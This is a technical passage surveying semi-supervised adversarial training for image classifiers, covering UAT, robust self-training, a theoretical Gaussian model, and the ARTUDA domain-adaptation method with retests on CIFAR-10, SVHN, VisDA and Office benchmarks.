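The online loss is VAT's penalty with a stronger attack of ten PGD steps. It uses the model's current prediction on the clean image as the target, so the target changes during training. The fixed loss instead uses a pseudo-label ŷ(x) from an ordinary classifier already trained on the labelled images. If the current model gives "bus" a probability of 0.6, the online loss trains it to give 0.6 on the perturbed image too, while the fixed loss with the pseudo-label "bus" trains it towards 1. The combined method, UAT++, adds five times the online loss to the fixed loss and uses the same perturbation for both to save computation.

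The online loss treats the clean prediction as a constant, as VAT does. When Uesato and colleagues removed this restriction and used no pseudo-labels, the network learned to give every class the same probability on unlabelled images. It still fitted the labelled images, but its test accuracy was close to chance even without an attack. The first section described this kind of failure as a theoretical possibility.

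The main test used 4,000 CIFAR-10 images with their labels and another 32,000 without, and 1,000 SVHN images with their labels and another 60,000 without. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | SVHN, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| VAT, adapted to this budget | about 39% | about 81% |
| UAT, online loss | about 45% | about 83% |
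| UAT++ | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| True labels for all images | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The VAT baseline finds its perturbation in a single gradient step, while the online loss uses ten. This made a 6.4-point difference on CIFAR-10 but only 1.6 on SVHN, perhaps because one step is nearly enough for SVHN's smaller perturbation budget.

UAT++ achieved most of the benefit that labels for the unlabelled images would have provided. The paper reports this share as over 95%, but its results work out to 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, robust accuracy was 47.7%.

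UAT also improved robustness when many of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Uesato and colleagues trained the pseudo-labeller on one half of the CIFAR-10 training images and UAT on the other half, with 4,000 true labels and 16,000 pseudo-labels. They raised the pseudo-labeller's error rate from 7% to 48% by giving it fewer training images. Robust accuracy stayed roughly constant up to an error rate of 23%, and at 48% it was still 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images. When they used the same pseudo-labels for ordinary training, clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for every point of pseudo-label error.

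They conclude that the unlabelled images mainly make predictions more stable, which doesn't require correct labels. Another possible reason that wrong pseudo-labels reduce robust accuracy only slightly is that they are most common on difficult images, where an attacker could probably have changed the predictions anyway.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues use only fixed pseudo-labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

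1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Theirs had 96.0% test accuracy.
2. Use it to assign pseudo-labels to 500,000 unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss at weight 6, taking half of each batch from the labelled images.

The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, but most of the other pictures show things outside CIFAR-10's classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier and, after removing near-copies of test images, used it to select the 50,000 most likely images for each class.

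One experiment compared robust self-training with a model trained on the same unlabelled images without pseudo-labels. This model applied the TRADES consistency penalty directly to the images, as VAT would, but with a multi-step attack. Robust accuracy was measured using PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255 and 40 steps from each of five random starts.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
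|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with the penalty on unlabelled images | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

The penalty alone gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy over TRADES but lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy. Robust self-training gained 7.1 points of robust accuracy and 4.8 points of clean accuracy. The TRADES network was slightly larger than the others, so the difference in size doesn't favour the new method.

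Adding entropy minimisation to the penalty made the results worse, although it had improved VAT's accuracy in Miyato and colleagues' experiments. On a smaller network, raising the entropy term's weight from 0 to 0.6 reduced clean accuracy from 81.5% to 60.0% and robust accuracy from 53.6% to 43.4%. At a weight of 3, clean accuracy was 19.1%.

Carmon and colleagues suggest that fixed pseudo-labels work better because they come from an ordinary classifier, which is more accurate than a robust network ever becomes during training. A network that learns from its own predictions has worse targets, and entropy minimisation probably makes it more confident in its mistakes. Uesato and colleagues also found that fixed pseudo-labels worked better than online targets on CIFAR-10 when they had many unlabelled images. Training with their online loss still gained about 13 points over training on labelled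 images alone, but they started from 4,000 labels, which left more room for improvement than 50,000 would have.

SVHN has 531,000 extra labelled images beyond its 73,000 core training images, so Carmon and colleagues could compare training with pseudo-labels to training with true labels. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, training on the core images alone gave 94.7% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised these to 97.1% and 86.0%, and using their true labels instead gave 97.5% and 86.4%. Only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, so this was an easy test of pseudo-labelling.

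Robust self-training also worked with fewer labels on CIFAR-10. With 8,000, it matched the robust accuracy of TRADES with all 50,000, and with 2,000 it fell about two percentage points short. However, the classifier that selected the unlabelled images had used all 50,000 labels.

### How much of the gain survives stronger tests

Uesato and colleagues also trained UAT++ on all the CIFAR-10 labels and 200,000 Tiny Images. Its robust accuracy under the 20-step attack was 62.2%, compared with 57.1% for a TRADES network of the same depth. A much stronger attack, which makes 20 attempts of 200 steps each towards every class, reduced these figures to 53.4% and 52.6%, narrowing the gap from 5.1 points to 0.8. A deeper network reached 56.3% under the stronger attack, so the extra images may help more when the network has enough capacity to fit them.

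Carmon and colleagues did not use this attack, but they ran another test that doesn't rely on an attack. They trained networks to give consistent predictions under heavy random noise and classified each test image by a vote over many noisy copies. A large enough majority proves with high confidence that no perturbation within a certain size can change the result. At a budget of 2/255, the unlabelled images raised the share of test images with a provably correct prediction from 58.6% to 63.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. The budget is only a quarter of the usual one, but the gain in robustness cannot come from gradient masking.

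### Why robustness can need more samples

Both papers explain their results with a simple model from Schmidt and colleagues (2018). Each input has d features and a label y of +1 or −1. The features equal yμ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, where μ is a fixed list of d numbers. The learner estimates μ by averaging yx over its labelled examples and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier. Its accuracies are

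$$\text{clean}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot w}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot w-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of μ is 1, σ is 10 and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.25. With one labelled example, each weight equals 1 plus an error with a standard deviation of 10. On a clean input, some errors raise the score and others lower it, so most of them cancel and accuracy is about 84%. The attacker, however, can shift every feature in whichever direction makes a mistake more likely, so the errors add up and robust accuracy is about 16%.

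With ten labelled examples, the errors are about a third as large, so clean accuracy rises to 99.9% and robust accuracy to about 85%. The learner therefore needs ten times as many examples to reach the same accuracy under attack. With the exact weights, both accuracies would be almost 100%, so the poor robustness comes entirely from a shortage of data. More data would not help in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

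Unlabelled examples can make up for this shortage of labelled ones. The classifier trained on one labelled example pseudo-labels about 84% of them correctly and 16% incorrectly. When the learner averages the pseudo-labelled examples, the incorrect 16% cancel an equal number of correct ones, which leaves 68% of the signal and the same amount of noise. The learner therefore needs 1/0.68², or about 2.2, times as many examples as it would with true labels, so about 22 unlabelled examples and one labelled example replace ten labelled ones.

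Carmon and colleagues prove this for the general case. If n₀ labels are enough for moderate clean accuracy, high robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to n₀ε²√(d/n₀). Schmidt and colleagues had shown that no method can reduce this number by more than a factor of roughly log d. The gap between the examples needed for clean and robust accuracy therefore grows with the number of features, d. Carmon and colleagues show that only n₀ of the examples need labels, if the learner has a constant factor more examples in total.

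In their 2026 paper on robust alignment, Wang, Ye and colleagues apply the same model to consistency training. They note that papers on adversarial training usually avoid additional data to keep comparisons fair, and use altered copies of the labelled images instead. But the theorem assumes new, independent examples, and a cropped copy of an image contains much less new information than a new image does. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, two strong methods of altering the labelled images gave robust accuracies of 47.4% and 51.2%, compared with 62.5% from new images.

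### Correct labels that raise clean error

The Gaussian model explains why robustness needs more data, but not why robust training lowers clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that a small sample can also cause this drop in accuracy. The drop occurs in the paper's setting even though a linear rule predicts every input perfectly, perturbed or not, and every perturbed training input has the correct label.

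Their example has three features. Suppose the true rule is y = 5x₁ + 2x₂, so x₃ has no effect, and the only training input is (1, 0, 0), with y = 5. Many rules fit this point, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest weights, (5, 0, 0). Its error on a new input is 2x₂. If x₂² averages 1, the mean squared error is 4.

Robust training adds a perturbed copy, (0.8, 0.5, 0.5). The true rule gives 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, so the label is still correct. Fitting both points requires the weights on x₂ and x₃ to add up to 2, and the smallest weights that do so are (5, 1, 1). The new rule is no longer affected by this perturbation, but its error is now x₃ − x₂. If x₃² averages 9 and the two features are uncorrelated, the mean squared error on clean data rises from 4 to 1 + 9 = 10, even though the added example is correctly labelled.

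The error increased because the training method favoured small weights without accounting for x₃ varying more than x₂. It split the weight equally between them, although a mistake on x₃ adds nine times as much error. Robust self-training uses unlabelled inputs to measure how much each feature varies. It still requires that perturbations not change the prediction, but it chooses the rule whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary rule, (5, 0, 0).

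This means minimising w₂² + 9w₃² while w₂ + w₃ = 2. The solution is w₂ = 1.8 and w₃ = 0.2, which gives a mean squared error of 0.2² × 1 + 0.2² × 9 = 0.4. Robust self-training therefore does better than both other rules, and the perturbation still doesn't affect its prediction.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard model it starts from. It moves from the standard model to the nearest one that meets the requirement about perturbations. This can't increase the distance to the true model, because the true model meets the requirement too. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports a similar result for points along a staircase-shaped curve, where robust self-training removed most of the extra clean error.

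On CIFAR-10, adding unlabelled images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training but did not eliminate it. Robust self-training, with Madry and colleagues' adversarial training in its last step, had 91.8% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% without unlabelled images. Ordinary training on the same labelled and unlabelled images had 96.4% clean accuracy. At smaller perturbation budgets, robust self-training had lower clean error than ordinary training on labelled images alone at every training-set size tested.

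Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised clean error most when there were few labelled images. This seems to conflict with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that it could help when data were scarce, but the two results may apply to different amounts of data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, for small perturbations, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks.

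### Unlabelled images from another distribution

Unlabelled images help most when they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, Uesato and colleagues raised robust accuracy from about 32% to 54.1% by adding 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding the same number of Tiny Images raised it to 48.6%.

With all the CIFAR-10 labels, increasing the number of Tiny Images from 200,000 to 500,000 lowered clean accuracy from 85.9% to 78.3%, and robust accuracy under the strongest attack from 53.4% to 49.0%. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of unsuitable images. Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 images from the same collection without this problem. They selected theirs with a classifier trained to recognise unsuitable images, but their training settings also differed, so selection may not fully explain the better results.

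In the Gaussian model, images unrelated to either class weaken the signal without reducing the noise. If only a share α of the unlabelled examples is relevant, the learner needs 1/α² times as many in total as it would if all were relevant. In the example above, it would need about 86 unlabelled examples instead of 22 if half were irrelevant.

Carmon and colleagues tested how relevant the unlabelled images need to be by replacing part of their 500,000 images with random Tiny Images. Robust accuracy under PGD was almost as high with 80% relevant images as with the original set. The gain over a baseline trained without unlabelled images was still clear with 50% relevant images, but negligible with none. Provable robustness was more sensitive to irrelevant images, and fell below the baseline when at most 20% of the images were relevant.

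Unlabelled images can also show the right classes in a different style. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, collected 500,000 images in a few hours by searching the web for words related to the CIFAR-10 classes. The predictions of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 matched the search labels for only 68% of them. Robust self-training with these images gave 58.8% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. The gain over TRADES was about half of what Carmon and colleagues achieved with the same type of network and the same number of images.

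They also varied the shift directly by adding noise to the unlabelled SVHN images. Robust accuracy improved at all four noise levels, but the improvement shrank as the noise increased.

Deng and colleagues extend the theory to two classes whose centres move between the labelled and unlabelled data. Their result depends on the ratio of the larger movement to the distance between the classes in the unlabelled data. If this ratio is below a constant of at most 1/4, and there are enough unlabelled examples, robust error can be as low as 1%. Once the ratio reaches 1/2, the worst-case robust error is at least 49%, about the same as guessing. This can happen if the unlabelled groups differ in a feature unrelated to the labelled classes. For example, if the task is to distinguish trucks from buses but the unlabelled groups are day and night images, a classifier built from those groups would learn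 to distinguish day from night.

Deng and colleagues prove that a shift in the unlabelled data does not always raise robust error. In their example, the unlabelled classes differ in the same direction as the labelled ones but lie closer together. Robust error is then provably no higher than with unlabelled data from the original distribution, and it was lower in their simulations.

Generated images can also serve as extra training data. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench used them, but its larger network makes their contribution hard to judge.

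In all these experiments, the experimenter can discard unlabelled images that don't resemble the test images, or give them less weight, but not in domain adaptation, where the unlabelled images are the ones the model has to classify. Pseudo-labels can also be much less accurate in domain adaptation. Carmon and colleagues' pseudo-labeller was right on 96.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, whereas Shu and colleagues' MNIST classifier was wrong on most SVHN images before adaptation. Wrong pseudo-labels are also more harmful there. If a pseudo-label on an extra CIFAR-10 image is wrong, correctly labelled images of the same kind can counteract it. With MNIST as the source and SVHN as the target, training includes no correctly labelled SVHN images, and any mistake the model learns from the pseudo-labels lowers its test accuracy.

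## ARTUDA: consistency on perturbed target images

Lo and Patel's ARTUDA (adversarially robust training for unsupervised domain adaptation) applies the consistency penalty to target images to make the model resist attacks on them. It uses VAT's penalty with a multi-step attack, as in UAT's online loss, and DANN's domain alignment to carry what the model learns from source labels over to the target images. VADA combines similar parts to raise accuracy, but also uses entropy minimisation, which ARTUDA leaves out.

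### The attack and the loss

For each target image x, ARTUDA searches for a perturbed copy x̃ whose prediction is as far as possible from the clean one. Each step changes every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the KL divergence:

$$\tilde x^{\,j+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\tilde x^{\,j}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\tilde x^{\,j}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(\tilde x^{\,j})\big)\Big)$$

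Π limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. The procedure is the PGD attack with the clean prediction in place of the true label. As in TRADES, the search must start slightly away from the clean image.

The full loss, for a labelled source image x_s and an unlabelled target image x_t, is

$$-\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x_s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tilde x_t)\big)+L_d(x_s,x_t)+L_d(x_s,\tilde x_t)$$

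The first term is the usual classification loss and the only one that uses labels. The second is the consistency penalty, with a weight λ of 1 in the main experiments. Lo and Patel describe it only as a KL loss between the two predictions, so the direction of the KL divergence shown here is taken from VAT. The last two terms both use DANN's alignment loss, one to make clean target images hard to tell apart from source images and the other to do the same for perturbed target images.

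As in VAT and UAT, the update treats the clean prediction as a constant, so the penalty does not directly correct a wrong clean prediction. Any correction has to come from the source labels, through alignment and the parameters both domains share.

### Choosing what to perturb

Lo and Patel chose this loss by comparing variants on VisDA-2017, with synthetic images as the source and photographs as the target. All the variants used DANN with a ResNet-50 network, and both training and testing used FGSM with a budget of 3 on the 0–255 scale. The last column below is the difference between the two accuracies, roughly the share of photographs that the model classifies correctly until an attacker perturbs them.

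| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Correct but flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DANN | 73.2% | 21.2% | 52.0% |
| Adversarial training on source images | 62.9% | 27.1% | 35.8% |
| Adversarial training on target images with pseudo-labels | 33.1% | 27.1% | 6.0% |
| L1 penalty on target images | 56.2% | 15.8% | 40.4% |
| L2 penalty on target images | 51.3% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| KL penalty on target images | 67.1% | 35.0% | 32.1% |

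Adversarial training on the synthetic images lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 5.9, so robustness on synthetic images transferred poorly to photographs. The KL penalty on the photographs raised accuracy under attack by 13.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.1.

The pseudo-labels came from an ordinary DANN model. Lo and Patel attribute the poor result to errors in these labels, but that can't be the whole explanation. A network that reproduced the pseudo-labels on clean photographs would have been about 73% accurate, while theirs was only 33.1% accurate. Wang and colleagues later trained on DANN's pseudo-labels (see the next section) and got 77.7% clean accuracy on VisDA, averaged over both directions of adaptation.

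The L1 and L2 penalties measure the change in the logits instead of the probabilities. L1 uses the absolute changes and L2 the squared ones. Lo and Patel don't explain why these did worse than KL divergence, but a two-class example suggests a reason. Suppose a perturbation changes one photograph's logits from (10, 0) to (8, 0) and another's from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). Each penalty is the same for both photographs, because one logit falls by 2 in each case. But the first photograph's top probability stays above 0.999, while the second's predicted class changes. The KL divergence is 0.0002 for the first and 0.46 for the second.

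The L1 and L2 penalties also grow when a perturbation adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attack used during training can therefore use its limited perturbation to make changes that would never cause an error, and training then works to suppress them. With L1, the network was less accurate under attack than the undefended one. Part of the difference may come from the penalty's weight, however, because the three losses have different scales and equal weights would not make them equally strong.

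### Better clean predictions raised both accuracies

The KL variant in the table aligned source images only with perturbed photographs. Lo and Patel then changed which photographs they used for alignment, and finally added perturbed source images with their labels.

| Photographs aligned with source images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Correct but flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed only | 67.1% | 35.0% | 32.1% |
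| Clean only | 67.3% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Clean and perturbed | 73.0% | 39.4% | 33.6% |
| Clean and perturbed, with perturbed source images added (three versions) | 61.3–63.4% | 41.6–42.3% | 19.7–21.8% |

Aligning both clean and perturbed images, rather than only perturbed ones, raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points and accuracy under attack by 4.4. Clean accuracy was then almost the same as without any defence. Lo and Patel were surprised that both accuracies rose, because TRADES usually raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

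Robust error is the sum of clean error and the share of photographs classified correctly until the attack changed the prediction. Clean error fell by 5.9 points, while the other share rose by 1.5. Robust accuracy therefore improved because more predictions were correct before the attack and enough of the newly correct ones withstood it, not because predictions became more stable.

The penalty makes this possible because its training target is the clean prediction. If the model classifies a clean photograph of a truck as a bus, the penalty trains it to classify perturbed copies as buses too. Once alignment has corrected the clean prediction, the penalty trains the model to classify the perturbed copies as trucks. Correcting clean predictions helps less in ordinary supervised training, because each training image has a label and the network already classifies nearly all of them correctly. DANN,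 by contrast, misclassifies more than a quarter of the VisDA photographs.

Alignment with clean photographs alone left clean accuracy at 67.3% and accuracy under attack at only 27.5%. Lo and Patel conclude that the perturbed photographs need their own link to the labelled source images. This seems plausible, but the version with both kinds of photograph has two alignment terms instead of one, which doubles the total weight on alignment. They did not test a single alignment term with twice the weight, so stronger alignment may account for some of the improvement.

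Adding perturbed source images brought back the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. In the most robust of the three versions, the share of photographs classified correctly when clean but wrongly when perturbed fell by 13.1 points, but clean error rose by 10.2 points, so robust accuracy rose by only 2.9. Lo and Patel decided that this gain was too small to justify the rise in clean error and left the perturbed source images out.

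### How the make-up of a batch changes the result

ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature using its mean and standard deviation over the mini-batch (the images the network processes together). During training, the prediction for one image therefore depends on the other images in its mini-batch.

Suppose a feature averages 4 over photographs and 2 over synthetic images, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. In a mini-batch of photographs, a photograph with a value of 5 is one standard deviation above the mean, so its normalised value is 1. In a mini-batch that is half synthetic, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the same photograph's normalised value is about 1.41.

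Lo and Patel kept the loss with both alignment terms and changed only how they grouped the images.

| Mini-batches at each training step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Source with clean target; perturbed target | 73.0% | 39.4% |
| Source; clean target with perturbed target | 68.2% | 37.0% |
| Source; clean target; perturbed target | 68.2% | 35.5% |
| All three together | 69.0% | 41.4% |

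The two arrangements that kept the source images apart did worse on both measures. Lo and Patel suggest that sharing a mini-batch passes information from source images to target images through the mean and standard deviation. Another possible cause is a mismatch between training and testing. If photographs have their own mini-batches, normalisation removes the average difference between them and the synthetic images during training. At test time, the network normally uses running averages collected throughout training. If these mix both domains, the difference reappears, and the classifier receives features unlike those it trained on.

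How images are grouped into mini-batches also affects the consistency penalty. If a clean photograph and its perturbed copy are in different mini-batches, the model's predictions for them can differ even when the perturbation is zero. Part of the penalty then measures the difference between the mini-batches.

For ARTUDA, Lo and Patel chose to put all the images together, the arrangement that gave the highest accuracy under attack. Its accuracy under attack was 2.0 points higher than the first arrangement's, but its clean accuracy was 4.0 points lower. They note that the first arrangement is still reasonable for someone who cares more about clean accuracy.

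### Results under PGD

For the main tests, Lo and Patel replaced FGSM with three steps of PGD in both training and testing, and kept the budget at 3. Besides VisDA, they used one task each from Office-31 and Office-Home. The Office-31 task adapts from digital SLR photos to webcam images of office objects in 31 categories, and the Office-Home task adapts from artistic images to clip art. The baselines were TRADES and the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, both designed for labelled images.

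| Training | VisDA, clean | VisDA, PGD | Office-31, clean | Office-31, PGD | Office-Home, clean | Office-Home, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DANN | 73.2% | 0.9% | 98.0% | 0.9% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 21.3% | 95.3% | 68.2% | 42.5% | 36.0% |
| TRADES | 64.0% | 29.7% | 88.4% | 66.4% | 49.3% | 41.6% |
| ARTUDA | 65.5% | 44.3% | 96.5% | 92.5% | 54.0% | 41.3% |

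On VisDA, ARTUDA's accuracy under PGD was 14.6 points higher than that of TRADES, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Its clean accuracy was still 7.7 points below that of the undefended model. Some of this loss came from training against PGD instead of FGSM, which lowered clean accuracy from 69.0% to 65.5% but raised accuracy under FGSM from 41.4% to 52.5%.

On Office-31, ARTUDA lost only 1.5 points of clean accuracy, and PGD flipped only 4.0% of the images from correct to wrong. The task is easy, since both domains are photographs of the same kinds of object and the undefended model is right 98% of the time.

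On Office-Home, ARTUDA was 4.7 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images but slightly less accurate under PGD. The attack could flip ARTUDA's correct predictions on 12.7% of images, compared with 7.7% for TRADES.

Testing with only three steps of PGD overstated the robustness of every defence. On VisDA, increasing the attack from three steps to 20 reduced accuracy from 44.3% to 40.7% for ARTUDA, from 29.7% to 19.4% for TRADES and from 21.3% to 13.3% for adversarial training. Lo and Patel remark that attacks of more than three steps are not noticeably stronger, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, especially for the baselines. The longer attack strengthens the case for ARTUDA, because its lead over TRADES grows to 21.3 points.

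ARTUDA was much less robust to MultAdv, an attack that multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them. Its accuracy fell to 27.3% on VisDA, 77.1% on Office-31 and 21.6% on Office-Home. The baselines did even worse on VisDA and Office-31. ARTUDA had trained only against additive perturbations, and its robustness to them transferred only partly to multiplicative ones.

Accuracy on VisDA also varied widely between classes. Under three-step PGD, ARTUDA classified 75.0% of aeroplanes correctly but only 9.2% of skateboards and 7.8% of trucks. TRADES did even worse on trucks, with 4.8%. Without the clean accuracy for each class, we can't tell whether the attack caused most of the errors on trucks or the model had already misclassified the clean images. If the model had already misclassified them, a stronger consistency penalty would not help.

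Lo and Patel also combined ARTUDA with two other alignment methods. JAN aligns several layers of the network jointly, and CDAN gives the discriminator the class predictions as well as the features. On VisDA, ARTUDA with JAN had 58.5% clean accuracy and 34.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With CDAN, it had 68.0% and 43.6%. Without a defence, both alignment methods had zero accuracy under this attack. RFA, which learns from robust pretrained teachers, had practically the same robust accuracy as ARTUDA with CDAN and 4.0 points more clean accuracy.

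### The penalty's weight and the checks on the attacks

In an appendix, Lo and Patel varied the weight λ on VisDA, going back to FGSM for training and testing.

| Weight λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68.9% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 66.1% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 41.1% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 54.4% |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by 21.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points. The same change lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points in Zhang and colleagues' TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, possibly because the TRADES penalty also changes the clean prediction, while ARTUDA's treats it as fixed. ARTUDA's penalty can still change clean predictions indirectly, through the shared parameters, but that effect seems to have been small here.

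The robustness gain needs confirming with a stronger attack. The networks were trained against FGSM and tested here only against FGSM, and a network can learn to resist a single gradient step without resisting several. Li and colleagues found gradient masking in some TRADES networks even after training against a multi-step attack. Lo and Patel kept the weight at 1 in their main experiments, so their PGD results don't show whether a weight of 5 would have been better.

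Clean accuracy in this table varies by up to 2.9 points with no clear pattern. The figures are given without ranges, so this may be variation between training runs. If so, some of the smaller differences between ARTUDA's variants, such as the 2-point difference used to choose the make-up of the mini-batches, could be due to chance. The gain from using both alignment terms is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

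The main results passed all the checks for masked gradients described in the first section. These checks can expose a badly broken evaluation but can't rule out subtler masking. The black-box attack was also weak, because Lo and Patel generated its perturbations on an undefended ResNet-18. ARTUDA's accuracy under this attack was within half a point of its clean accuracy on every dataset. Lo and Patel did not run AutoAttack.

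They also measured how far PGD moved the network's internal features. ARTUDA's features moved less than those of the other methods, which fits its higher robustness. But this distance can't replace a test with labels, because features that were the same for every image would have a distance of zero and be useless for classification.

### Retests by other groups

Wang and colleagues tested ARTUDA with AutoAttack on all 46 pairs of domains in four benchmarks. One of these, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. They kept DANN as the alignment method, used a budget of 2/255, and chose among 20 random settings for each pair (10 on VisDA) using labelled target images.

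| Benchmark | Undefended DANN, clean | ARTUDA, clean | ARTUDA, PGD | ARTUDA, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20 pairs | 69.9% | 74.3% | 70.6% | 70.3% |
| Office-Home, 12 pairs | 57.4% | 54.6% | 39.0% | 37.1% |
| PACS, 12 pairs | 81.1% | 74.6% | 60.5% | 58.1% |
| VisDA, 2 pairs | 73.0% | 58.9% | 47.6% | 46.2% |

AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points more than 20-step PGD did, so ARTUDA's robustness in these tests does not seem to come from masked gradients.

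ARTUDA improved clean accuracy on the digits by 4.4 points on average. Clean accuracy rose from 82.6% to 92.6% when the model was adapted from SVHN's house numbers to MNIST's handwritten digits. VADA and DIRT-T also made large gains on this task, where the target classes form clear groups. A penalty intended for defence can therefore have the effect that VADA was designed for. But on VisDA, ARTUDA lost 14.1 points of clean accuracy. Lo and Patel found a drop about half as large, but they tested only adaptation from synthetic images to photographs.

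Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, found a much larger loss on Office-31. They used CDAN as the base method and tested all six source-target pairs of the dataset's domains, which are Amazon product pictures, webcam photographs and digital SLR (DSLR) photographs.

| Source → target | Undefended CDAN, clean | ARTUDA, clean | ARTUDA, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
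| Amazon → DSLR | 91.8% | 47.8% | 45.6% |
| Amazon → Webcam | 94.2% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| DSLR → Amazon | 73.4% | 42.9% | 33.1% |
| DSLR → Webcam | 98.5% | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| Webcam → Amazon | 71.4% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| Webcam → DSLR | 99.8% | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| Average | 88.2% | 63.6% | 56.5% |

Most of ARTUDA's errors under attack here were already errors on clean images. On average, the model misclassified 36.4% of images before any attack, and AutoAttack caused errors on only another 7.1%. Its predictions were stable but often wrong, and a consistency penalty cannot detect that failure.

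Lo and Patel reported 96.5% clean accuracy on Office-31, but they tested only DSLR to Webcam, one of the two easiest pairs. This explains part of the gap between their result and the retest average. The retest gave 88.8% on that pair, and its average is much lower mainly because of the four pairs that include Amazon. The difficulty of those pairs does not account for the whole loss, since on Amazon to DSLR undefended CDAN classified 91.8% of images correctly and ARTUDA only 47.8%.

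Huang and colleagues argue that direct consistency between clean and perturbed target predictions harms adaptation, but their own results suggest that other causes contributed. They trained CDAN with a version of TRADES that puts a KL penalty on target images and adds perturbed source images. The resulting model had 78.8% clean accuracy on the same six pairs, 15.2 points more than ARTUDA, but only 32.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The section on DART (2025) examines their claim about consistency.

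Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both tested ARTUDA on Office-Home, using a ResNet-50 network and averaging over the same 12 pairs of domains. ARTUDA's clean accuracy was 2.8 points below the undefended model's in Wang and colleagues' tests and 26.6 points below it in Huang and colleagues' tests, where it fell from 68.9% to 42.3%. Both groups tested the method with the penalty included, so something else in the set-up must explain much of the difference.

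The perturbation budget is one possible explanation. Huang and colleagues set the attack limit at 0.1. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, this is about 25/255, more than eight times the budget that Lo and Patel used. Training with such large perturbations could easily reduce clean accuracy a lot, particularly on small datasets such as Office-31's DSLR domain, which has only 498 images for 31 categories.

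However, the attacks in the retest seem weak for this limit. In Lo and Patel's test from DSLR to Webcam, three PGD steps with a budget of 3/255 reduced an undefended DANN model to 0.9% accuracy. The 40-step PGD attack by Huang and colleagues left undefended CDAN with 45.6%, and AutoAttack left it with 13.4%. CDAN is unlikely to be naturally that robust, because Lo and Patel measured 0% for it on VisDA under 20-step PGD. ARTUDA's 56.5% under AutoAttack may therefore overstate its robustness on Office-31.

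Tuning may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each pair of domains. They also froze the batch normalisation layers, so the composition of a mini-batch could not affect the predictions. Lo and Patel's results show that batch composition alone can change ARTUDA's clean accuracy by almost 5 points. A retest that grouped the images differently, or kept settings chosen for another method, could lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

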